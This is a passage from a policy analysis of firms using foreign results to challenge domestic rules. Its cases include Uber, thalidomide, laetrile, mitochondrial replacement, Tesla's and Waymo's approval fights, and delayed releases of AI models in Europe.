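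Hughes accepts a company's defense that it broke an unjust law if no one could reasonably think the law just, as with racial segregation. This defense does not cover taxi rules, because reasonable people can support them to limit traffic, protect passengers or give drivers a decent income.

He also thinks breaking a rule to change it can deny other people a say. Suppose 90 percent of a city's residents want to ban short-term rentals of whole apartments, but the other 10 percent rent theirs out anyway. The city cannot catch most of them without intrusive surveillance, so the ban stops working even though most residents wanted it.

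Hughes concludes that a business must obey a rule if the business relies on large or complex property rights, if informed people can reasonably defend the rule, and if everyone has a meaningful chance to influence the law by argument. He admits that real democracies often fail to meet the last condition, but he argues that a company that can get a hearing should still use the political process, even if poorer citizens cannot get one.

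Philadelphia is a hard case for this view. The agency that regulated taxis there had a reputation for political patronage, and medallion owners may have had too much influence over it. Hughes accepts Uber's launch in 2014, when it was unclear whether the taxi rules applied. But he thinks that once a court ruled that they did, Uber should have stopped and gone to the state legislature. Uber already employed well-connected lobbyists, and the legislature changed the law in 2016, which suggests that legislators would have listened earlier.

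Kang sees more value in what the companies did. Most people had never thought about medallion rules, and they could not easily judge ride-hailing until they tried it. If Uber had obeyed San Francisco's early order to stop, few residents would have known what they were losing. Launching first turned an obscure question into something like a referendum, and officials had to take notice of the result.

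The public can also side against a company. Electric-scooter companies copied Uber's tactics, but their scooters blocked sidewalks and annoyed people, and cities restricted them without much backlash. New York enforced strict limits on Airbnb after residents complained about rising rents and noisy tourists. Kang does not claim that these companies are public-spirited. He limits the argument to rules that elected governments enforce, since a competitor suing for damages has no reason to care how popular a company is.

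Neither argument accounts well for harms to people who don't use the service. Hughes cites a study that found ride-hailing was the biggest contributor to growing traffic congestion in San Francisco between 2010 and 2016. A bus passenger stuck in that traffic also has a stake in the rules, but Uber's emails about council votes go to its users.

Austin is a difficult case for Kang's argument because the city held a referendum and the companies lost. Kang treats the vote as evidence that the process reflects public opinion and mentions the state's later override only in a footnote. Hughes's argument gives less reason to criticize the companies here, because they stopped operating in Austin after they lost and the change came through an elected legislature, which is roughly what he says Uber should have sought in Philadelphia. Austin's voters may still feel cheated, but their complaint is about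 how Texas divides power between cities and the state.

Much of Hughes's argument does not apply when the first step is legal where it happens. A Mexican clinic that treats Americans under Mexican law is not breaking the rules that its American competitors have to follow. The American rule also stays in force while people argue about it, so its supporters still have a say in whether it changes.

Hughes's argument still applies when people in the home jurisdiction use the offshore product. He thinks Airbnb acts wrongly when it knowingly lists illegal apartments, even in cities where the listing itself is legal, because it profits from helping hosts break the law. By the same reasoning, an offshore exchange that knowingly profits from Americans who get around its restrictions would act wrongly even if its own government had no objection. His concern for fair argument could also count against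 a company that hides its bad results abroad, since opponents at home cannot respond to evidence they never see.

A lawful launch abroad also weakens Kang's defense. New Yorkers turned against Airbnb partly because they had to live next door to its guests. When a company launches in another country, voters at home may hear a lot about how convenient the service is without experiencing the nuisance it causes people there.

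## Cases where the rules held or became stricter

In most of the famous cases where a company used results from elsewhere against a rule, the rule was loosened or dropped, partly because that outcome made the cases famous. When a rule stays the same, newspapers have little to report, and the company may quietly comply or close. UberPop's failure in the Netherlands, the end of FTX's application to the CFTC and the robotaxi bills that have stalled in some American states attracted attention because the companies were already well known. If a small clinic spends two years trying to change a law and fails, there may be no record of the attempt.

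Suppose, using invented figures, that companies use results from abroad to challenge 100 rules, and 10 of the rules fall. If journalists and scholars write about nine of the rules that fell but only nine of the 90 that held, a reader will find 18 cases. The route will seem to work about half the time, when it works one time in ten.

Even a complete list of challenges would not show that the foreign results caused rules to fall. If similar rules fell just as often in the same years without any launch abroad, the launches probably achieved nothing. To find out, a researcher would have to list challenges as they began, before anyone knew the outcomes, and also follow similar rules that nobody challenged from abroad. Tzur's study of ride-hailing in the 40 largest American cities does part of this by including the cities that refused as well as those that gave in.

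American rules held or became stricter in the cases of thalidomide, laetrile and mitochondrial replacement. Choosing cases for that outcome creates the opposite bias from choosing cases where rules weakened. Three such cases cannot show how often rules hold, or prove that any one feature of a rule protects it. All three also involve federal drug law, which requires permission before a company sells a drug, so they are a poor guide to laws like California's SB 53 that let a developer release a product without prior permission. They are more useful for showing how particular rules survived.

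### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative with supposedly no side effects. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Grünenthal licensed the drug to an American company, Richardson-Merrell, which applied to the FDA in September 1960. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a recently hired medical officer. Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug.

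The drug had a strong foreign record, with about three years of heavy use and many approvals, but Kelsey kept asking for better safety data and grew concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults. In November 1961, while the application was still pending, doctors in West Germany connected the drug to severe birth defects and Grünenthal withdrew it there. WETA counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

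The American cases occurred even though the FDA never approved thalidomide. About 20,000 American patients took the drug in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. The approval rule kept it out of pharmacies, but weak rules on testing let it reach patients.

Thalidomide was sold for about four years before the danger became clear. The birth defects didn't appear until months after a woman took the drug, and a doctor then had to connect them with a pill from early pregnancy. The defects were so unusual that a cluster of them was hard to miss. If thalidomide had instead caused a modest rise in miscarriages, which are common, it might have stayed on sale much longer.

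Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, already had a bill to tighten drug regulation. It gained support in July 1962, when news reports described how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed the resulting amendments on 10 October. Hamburg, in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, written when she was FDA commissioner, calls them Congress's response to the births of malformed children "in Europe and elsewhere". West Germany and Britain also reformed their rules, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*.

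The best-known part of the new law, the requirement to prove that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide on its own, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. The new powers over drug testing were more relevant, since the 20,000 patients had received the drug in trials.

Visible harm abroad therefore helped pass a bill that its sponsor had wanted for other reasons. People who want stricter rules can use a foreign example as opportunistically as companies that want looser ones. Peltzman later criticized the part of the 1962 law that the thalidomide disaster did least to justify.

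### Laetrile

Unlike thalidomide, which had no organized American patients demanding it, laetrile had a large movement behind it. In the 1920s Ernst Krebs Sr. proposed that amygdalin, a substance from apricot pits and almonds that can release cyanide, could kill cancer cells. *Unproven methods of cancer management. Laetrile* (1991) describes the theory as inconsistent with biochemical facts and reports that Krebs's son revised it at least twice. In many animal experiments in the 1970s, laetrile did not kill tumors.

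The FDA never approved laetrile, so Americans went to clinics in Tijuana, just across the Mexican border. By 1978 more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken it. Supporters also campaigned in state capitals, and by the end of the decade at least fifteen states, including Arizona, Florida and Illinois, had legalized its use.

These victories had limited effect because federal law still prohibited shipping an unapproved drug from one state to another. Cancer patients sued the federal government and won in the lower courts. An appeals court held that the law's standards of safety and effectiveness had "no reasonable application" to people dying of cancer. *Laetrile* (1979), a legal review in a medical journal, criticizes the lower courts for possibly letting emotion interfere with rational decisions, and warns that the same emotion was creating political pressure for change.

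In *United States v. Rutherford*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 18 June 1979. The law made no exception for the terminally ill, and the Court saw no need to read one into it, because a dying patient can still lose something by choosing a useless drug over one that might help. Congress would have to write any exception.

The National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency, had meanwhile looked for evidence that laetrile worked. It collected records of patients who seemed to have benefited and discarded 26 cases with too little documentation. It then mixed the rest with records of conventional treatment and showed them to 12 cancer specialists, who did not know which treatment each patient had received. The specialists judged that six of 68 courses of laetrile had produced a response, two of them complete.

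Because the institute had started from apparent successes, the 9 percent figure is not a true success rate. The institute could not draw a firm conclusion from the records, so it sponsored a trial.

Moertel, Fleming and colleagues (1982), in *A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer*, gave 178 patients laetrile at commonly used doses, along with the diet, enzymes and vitamins that its promoters recommended. Most of the patients were in good general condition, and a third had never had chemotherapy. Supporters therefore could not easily blame a bad result on an incorrect regimen or on patients being close to death.

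The researchers found that laetrile did not eliminate or stabilize tumors, improve symptoms or help patients live longer. Several patients had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or blood levels of cyanide approaching the lethal range. Moertel and colleagues concluded that laetrile was "a toxic drug that is not effective as a cancer treatment".

The trial had no control group, and CAM-Cancer, which reviews alternative cancer treatments, reports that nobody has run a randomized trial of laetrile. The lack of a control group matters less here than in the ibogaine study, because advanced tumors rarely shrink without treatment, while depression often lifts without it. If laetrile shrank tumors in 5 percent of patients, there should have been about nine such cases in a trial of this size. The trial was less suited to ruling out a small gain in survival, because that would require a comparison with similar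 untreated patients.

Laetrile faded from American politics in the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much the trial contributed. The Supreme Court had already ruled against the patients, and in November 1980 the actor Steve McQueen died after cancer treatment in Mexico that included laetrile. Demand did not disappear. Clinics in Tijuana continued to offer the drug, and the medical research network Cochrane published a review of the evidence as late as 2015. Washington and Indiana still had laetrile laws in their codes decades after the trial.

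The federal rule survived mainly because the states could not override it and the Supreme Court would not create an exception. Both were true before Moertel's team published anything. The trial probably mattered more afterwards, because a politician who took up the cause would have had to explain away a test that followed the promoters' own methods.

Congress eventually created the kind of exception the patients in *Rutherford* wanted, in the 2018 right-to-try law. The law does not help laetrile's supporters, because it covers only drugs still in active development. But it shows that whether a rule counts as having held can depend on the period examined.

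### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA cause disease, sometimes fatal, in roughly one in 5,000 births. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors take a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and replace its nucleus with the one from the mother's egg, either before or after fertilization. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from its parents and a little from the donor, which is why newspapers call the method "three-parent IVF".

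John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, used the method for a woman who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease. A boy was born in April 2016. A letter from the FDA (2017) to Zhang shows that his firm created the embryo in the United States and exported it to Mexico for implantation, although reports often describe the whole procedure as done in Mexico. The FDA told him the export had not met the requirements of American law, so this was not a lawful foreign launch of the kind Próspera's clinics offer.

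Zhang tried to use the result at home. In the month of the birth, he asked the FDA for a meeting about a clinical trial and promised not to use the technique again in the United States without permission. The agency refused to meet him. His companies kept advertising the method as "the first proven treatment for certain genetic disorders" and as a solution to age-related infertility. In its August 2017 letter, the FDA asked him how he would correct the violation.

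The FDA had refused the meeting because of a restriction that Congress has attached to the agency's funding since December 2015. Normally a company that wants to test a drug on people files an application and can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The restriction, which appears in full in U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5371*, forbids the agency from spending money even to acknowledge an application involving a heritable genetic change to an embryo, and treats any such application as not received. Good evidence from abroad cannot help an applicant, because the FDA may not consider the application.

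In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the restriction from its spending bill after scientists, patient advocates and bioethicists asked for a change. The full Appropriations Committee restored it about two weeks later with bipartisan support. The restriction covers both mitochondrial replacement and the editing of an embryo's genes, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*, which welcomed the full committee's decision, reports that it was sometimes unclear which of the two the committee was discussing. Debate over gene editing had intensified the year before, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui claimed to have used it on embryos (Advisory Board, 2019). His experiment abroad probably made it harder to win permission for mitochondrial replacement in the United States.

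The restriction was still in force in early December 2026. The House's spending bill for fiscal 2027 keeps it, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). That bill had not become law, but *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) describes a stopgap measure to fund the government until 11 December. Such measures normally carry existing conditions forward.

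A restriction that expires every year can still be hard to remove, because each year's bill starts from the text of the last one. Opponents have to persuade a committee to delete the restriction, while supporters usually have to do nothing. Its critics are right that this is a poor way to make a decision about medicine. Even the Center for Genetics and Society, which wants to keep the restriction, says that burying it in a spending bill is a terrible way to make policy.

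Britain's Parliament legalized mitochondrial donation in 2015 for people at very high risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease, and the HFEA, the country's fertility regulator, assesses every application individually. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors referred 196 women to the British program. The regulator had approved all 32 applications it had decided, and eight children had been born, including a pair of identical twins.

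All eight were healthy at birth and were developing normally. One later had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. The doctors could not tell whether the technique had contributed to either problem. A companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025), found that between zero and 16 percent of the mitochondrial DNA in the children's blood carried the mother's mutation. McFarland and colleagues consider those levels too low to cause disease.

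These results are encouraging, and the program reports its failures too. Of the 22 women who reached the fertilization stage, 14 had no confirmed pregnancy. But eight children is a very small sample. If the technique left one child in ten with a dangerous amount of faulty DNA, there would still be about a 43 percent chance that none of the eight would have it. The danger is real because a few of the mother's mitochondria travel with the nucleus and can multiply. Hyslop and colleagues cite a study of infertility patients in which one of six babies had 40 to 60 percent of its mitochondrial DNA from the mother. That is not known to be dangerous when the mother's mitochondria are healthy, but it could be disastrous for a family with mitochondrial disease. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026), in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, also say it is still uncertain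 how reliably the technique prevents disease.

The British results would be a good reason to let the FDA consider a small, closely monitored trial. But Congress renewed the restriction in November 2025, four months after the results came out, in the law that ended a 43-day government shutdown. Few members probably weighed the British evidence before that vote, so the renewal is only weak evidence against the theory that officials loosen rules when foreign use shows people what they are missing.

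The small number of people who would benefit also helps explain why the restriction has lasted. Britain approved 32 women in about eight years. The United States has roughly five times as many people, so a similar program there might approve about 20 women a year. Uber had far more drivers than that in Miami-Dade County alone. Opponents can also point to alternatives such as donated eggs or genetic testing of embryos. But testing does not help a woman whose eggs all carry the fault, and a donated egg would not give her a genetically related child.

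Infertility patients are a much larger group than patients with mitochondrial disease. *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*, published by BioNews, reports that clinics in some countries now sell mitochondrial donation to women without mitochondrial disease to "rejuvenate" older eggs. Liu (2026), summarizing an investigation by the journal *Nature* in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, reports that one clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400. The evidence that the technique helps these women is thin. In a 2023 study without a control group, three of six women under 36 and three of 19 women aged 36 to 39 had a baby. In a 2019 study, also without a control group, one of 30 participants did.

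Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, reads the recent research more favorably and argues that American legal barriers are harming infertile patients and their children. If many of those patients come to agree, they could put much more pressure on Congress to lift the restriction than families with mitochondrial disease have. The clinics' results would be a weaker reason to lift it than the British results, especially since many of the children born through the clinics may have no long-term medical follow-up.

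## Self-driving cars: records from elsewhere put before reluctant regulators

Tesla and Waymo have each gathered driving records in places that allow their vehicles and shown them to officials in places that don't. These are the closest tests so far of the two-step route on an AI system. Tesla's software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Many North American drivers use it, and Tesla wants to sell it throughout Europe. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and wants to open in others, including Washington, D.C., and New York.

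By early December 2026 Tesla was close to winning permission across the European Union, while Waymo, which had much better safety evidence, had failed in both of those cities.

### How a car gets permission in Europe

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. In Europe, a national authority must approve a vehicle or component before it goes on sale, a process called type approval. Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which issues about 50,000 type approvals a year.

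European rules did not allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads, so Tesla used a procedure for new technologies that conflict with existing requirements. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those requirements demand. One country can then approve it provisionally for its own roads, and other countries may recognize that approval. Extending the approval to the whole EU requires votes in favor from at least 55 percent of member states (15 of the 27), which together must contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

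If the vote passes, the European Commission has to adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Any manufacturer, not just Tesla, could then use the adapted rules.

### Tesla's campaign and its American numbers

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Elon Musk asked European customers to press their regulators to approve the system, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Later that month, Tesla announced on X that RDW had committed to approving it in February 2026, and invited people to thank the agency. RDW replied publicly that it had agreed only to a schedule, and that Tesla still had to show that the system met the requirements. It asked people to stop contacting it, because the messages took up staff time and would not affect the decision. When Tesla publicized another expected date, RDW answered that it was still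 reviewing the test results.

The pressure spread to other countries. Musk wrote that delay in France "will result in deaths", and Tesla owners flooded the French transport minister's page with comments, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Owners also emailed officials in Sweden and Norway. Uber used the same tactic in Miami, but Tesla's customers already owned the cars and were asking for a feature they did not yet have.

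Tesla also sent regulators its American safety figures. It said in one slide that cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Stan's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026) summarizes a Reuters review in which independent researchers called such comparisons invalid. According to 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same review, Tesla counted only its own cars' crashes that set off an airbag, but compared them with American crashes of all kinds, including minor ones.

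That mismatch alone can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary cars have ten crashes over some distance, two of which set off an airbag. An equally safe system would have the same record, but comparing its two airbag crashes with the ordinary cars' ten total crashes would make it look five times safer. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with an American fleet that is much older on average, and newer cars have more safety equipment whoever is driving.

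Some officials were unimpressed by Tesla's statistics. An employee of Norway's road authority told several owners that the company had produced the figures itself and that they were hard to compare with official ones. But when the Greek authorities announced plans to allow the system, they cited North American data showing that it greatly reduced crashes. The Greek ministry did not answer when Reuters asked whether the data came from Tesla.

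### What the Dutch regulator checked

RDW approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026, after about 18 months of joint testing with Tesla. It did not treat the American record as sufficient evidence. European cars run different software, and RDW warned that the two versions are "not comparable one-to-one".

The agency ran its own tests instead. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. The agency also used data from cars that had driven 1.8 million kilometers in Europe with the system. It compared them with recent Teslas that lacked FSD and met European safety rules, a far better baseline than the average American car. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

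This is close to what supporters of the two-step route say should happen. Foreign use gave a regulator reason to look at a product that its rules excluded, and the regulator then gathered evidence that the company had not selected.

The review was less independent than that account suggests. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators that Reuters obtained. Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting the test methods. It also disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work, and RDW proposed a less detailed review. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the emails and questioned RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine and that it assesses every company objectively.

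Outsiders cannot easily settle that dispute because much of the evidence is confidential. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep its European safety file sealed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, suggested that Tesla give its raw data to a university and let qualified researchers check its claims.

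Tesla produced a weak safety study for European regulators. It compared cars that Tesla's professional engineers drove using FSD with cars that ordinary owners drove without it. The engineers had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted other events, such as hard braking and honking. All seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the study for Reuters said it provided no evidence that the system prevents deaths.

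RDW's claims became more modest. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but after questions in the Dutch parliament in June it said "at least as safe". By then nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands without what RDW called "relevant incidents". That record is reassuring about common failures but not about deaths, because ordinary Dutch traffic, with roughly five deaths per billion kilometers driven, would probably have had none over that distance either.

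RDW now requires Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of yearly. This should improve the evidence, and regulators elsewhere could copy the requirement.

### Other regulators' doubts

The Dutch approval gave Tesla a record inside the EU, and Claims Journal reports that other countries' regulators relied heavily on the Dutch research. Their decisions are therefore not independent checks, and if RDW overlooked a flaw, ten more countries could approve the system without finding it. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected early on that a closed committee could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on a single national approval.

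Traficom did make its own assessment of the system, which was positive overall. It thought the software often made safer decisions than a human driver and reacted faster in many situations. But it worried about overtaking on Finland's winding two-way roads, where hills and bends can block the cameras' view. It also asked how well drivers could take over after a sudden mistake, since they would first have to move their hands to the wheel, which might already be turning.

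Traficom describes the driver's attention as the system's main protection against risk, so American reports of sleeping Tesla drivers matter in Europe. Popa reports that a congressman has asked the US road-safety agency whether Tesla's monitoring of drivers works. Tesla can answer that the European software is different, but doing so also weakens its use of American crash figures.

The most contentious feature let drivers set the car to travel up to 50 percent above the speed limit it detected. Tesla argued that the car needed this flexibility when it misread a sign or when other traffic was moving faster. Sweden and France objected to the speeding. Germany had similar concerns and also thought the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading.

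Tesla gave way on both points. It agreed with Germany in September to limit the margin to 10 percent, and it offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the lower limit in November.

The new limit may not stop all the speeding, because the margin depends on the speed limit that the car detects, and a Belgian safety group found that the system often misread speed limits. If the car misreads a limit of 50 kilometers per hour as 80, a 10 percent margin lets it travel at 88.

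### The vote in December

Italy's approval of Tesla's FSD system in November brought the number of countries allowing it to 12, including the Netherlands and Finland, according to Prior (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. Loupia (2026) reports in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* that France, whose transport minister had refused the system in July, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favor of EU approval.

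Tesla may still need more support. The 12 countries have only about 29 percent of the EU's population. If all 12 vote yes along with Germany and France, Tesla would have 14 countries with about 62 percent, just short of both thresholds. One more large country, such as Spain or Poland, would be enough.

The committee had discussed Tesla's assisted-driving system at two earlier meetings without voting. The draft agenda for 15 December is the first to mention a possible vote, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. The Commission has also confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval (Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

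It is hard to say why German and French officials changed their minds. The French minister softened his tone after speaking with Musk, which suggests pressure helped. But Tesla had also fixed the two things Germany complained about most. The American record probably helped get regulators to consider Tesla's case, but the Dutch approval and the changes to the product seem to have done more to win votes.

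### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has much more evidence. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers analyzed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for Waymo driving more in some neighborhoods than others. Waymo's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles through September 2025, show about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes.

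The paper went through peer review, but Waymo employees wrote it. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Swiss Re had its own data on human drivers, though Waymo staff took part in this study too. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, so outsiders can check many of the incidents that Waymo counts.

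Differences this large would be hard to explain by chance or a slightly unfair comparison. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because American drivers as a whole would have about one or two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The 2025 paper also covered city streets, not freeways.

Crash rates leave out other problems. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that traffic jams on 4 July 2026 and failures during power outages brought more complaints in that city. A stopped car that blocks a fire engine may hit nothing and hurt no passenger, so it would barely affect Waymo's statistics.

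### Washington, D.C., and New York

Washington, D.C., lets companies test automated cars with a person behind the wheel, but Waymo needed a change in the law to carry passengers without one. In early 2026 it asked residents to contact city officials. That June the *Washington Informer*, a local newspaper, published Waymo's article *Navigating the Future* (2026), which presented driverless cars as safer, fairer and better for the environment. *Waymo, The Informer Conduct Conversation About Autonomous Vehicles* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company and the newspaper held a public discussion the next month, which covered jobs and access to transport in neglected neighborhoods.

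Concern about jobs remained an obstacle. In October Janeese Lewis George, a council member then expected to become the next mayor, wrote that Washington was "facing a jobs crisis" and that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" when AI threatened so many jobs. *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reproduces her statement.

On 12 November the DC council's transportation committee voted down a bill to allow driverless taxis (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that council members and activists had debated both job losses and public safety. Waymo's record had therefore not ended the argument about safety either.

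New York State law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers' groups had opposed the plan. The city had let Waymo test up to eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel, and that permission expired in 2026.

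Bills to allow driverless taxis have stalled in other states too. The Teamsters union, which represents many professional drivers, has campaigned in states such as Massachusetts for laws that would require a human operator on board. These opponents are more sympathetic than most of the taxi companies that fought Uber because they can present themselves as workers protecting their livelihoods.

The successes in other states are weaker evidence for the route than they look. Texas passed its law allowing driverless cars in 2017, years before Waymo had a large safety record. Waymo went to places that already allowed driverless cars, so its presence there does not show that its results persuaded anyone.

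### The federal bill

A federal law could help Waymo in states where it has not persuaded regulators with its evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would pre-empt state rules on how automated driving systems perform and require developers to make a documented case that their vehicles are safe. A subcommittee narrowly approved it in February. Like the CLARITY Act, it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

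Supporters of a federal bill argue that a car should not need a different design in every state, and that federal engineers are better placed than city councils to judge a safety case. Critics answer that local people have to live with the cars. Even if the bill passed, it might not open New York to self-driving cars, because states have traditionally controlled traffic laws and drivers' licenses. The bill's wording would determine whether a rule about keeping a hand on the wheel counts as a traffic law or as a limit on the technology.

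People have also used the cars' record in host cities to argue for stricter federal rules. San Francisco's leaders supported a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin to stop automated vehicles from blocking emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The Trump administration was developing its own safety requirements in response to mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

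### Evidence, jobs or local control

Waymo had better safety evidence than Tesla but did no better, partly because the two companies had to persuade different kinds of officials. RDW had to answer a technical question, whether Tesla's system was at least as safe as the rules required, and it could run tests to find out. Washington's council, by contrast, could consider anything its members cared about.

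Tesla's system also keeps the driver in the seat, so it threatens few jobs, while Waymo's business depends on removing the driver. Safety data cannot settle the dispute over jobs, because someone could accept the data and still oppose the service. In an example with an invented fleet and human crash rate, Waymo runs 500 taxis in a city and each drives 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 25 million miles. If human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, they would have five over that distance. Waymo's 85 percent reduction would prevent about four of them a year, provided the rides replaced human driving and did not draw people off buses. If each taxi replaced two full-time drivers, 1,000 people would need other work.

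Waymo's supporters have a strong reply: cities do not usually keep a dangerous product on the road to protect its operators' jobs. A city worried about drivers could tax robotaxi rides and use the money to help them. If Washington later passes a bill that includes help for workers, and nothing new has emerged about safety, that would be good evidence that jobs were the real obstacle.

Local control explains less of the difference. Washington and New York made their own decisions, but EU countries were also free to refuse the Dutch approval, and 11 of them recognized it. Those countries could rely on a regulator they trusted, whereas no American agency had tested Waymo's cars and certified them as safe before other places had to decide.

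## AI models withheld from regulated markets and the pressure on AI rules

Tesla needed a regulator's permission to offer its driving software in Europe. Companies usually don't need permission to release a new chatbot there, so when a model is missing from Europe, the company has normally chosen to withhold it. The company also gives the reason, and Markeviciute (2026) observes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly blame European law.

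### How often models arrive late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the fullest count of delayed or withheld models. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

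Those shares come to about 41 and 26 releases. Their sum is close to the study's total of 68 cases, so it seems that a model that was late in both markets is counted twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

Most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more of these problems than text models did. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so GovAI attributes the difference between them to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on what the law means for AI.

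Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. By GovAI's measure, the UK never had to wait for the best model, and the EU waited once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's website. European developers could build on that model from the same day as American ones.

Delays also became rarer. GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 of a company keeping a publicly released model out of either market. By then, the companies had built up their compliance staff and regulators had answered some of the open questions. This fits the Brussels effect better than a campaign of withholding, because the companies mostly released their models in Europe without waiting for a new data protection law.

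GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period it studied, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Releases after August 2026 will be a much better test.

The study's main weakness is that public explanations come largely from the companies, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator. Even if a third of the 56 regulatory cases were excuses, regulation would still explain 37 of the 68, or slightly more than half. The study also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship and leaves out Apple, which has had the most public dispute. It cannot show whether a company held a model back out of legal caution or to put pressure on a government.

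John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules, according to Markeviciute.

### Apple's assistant

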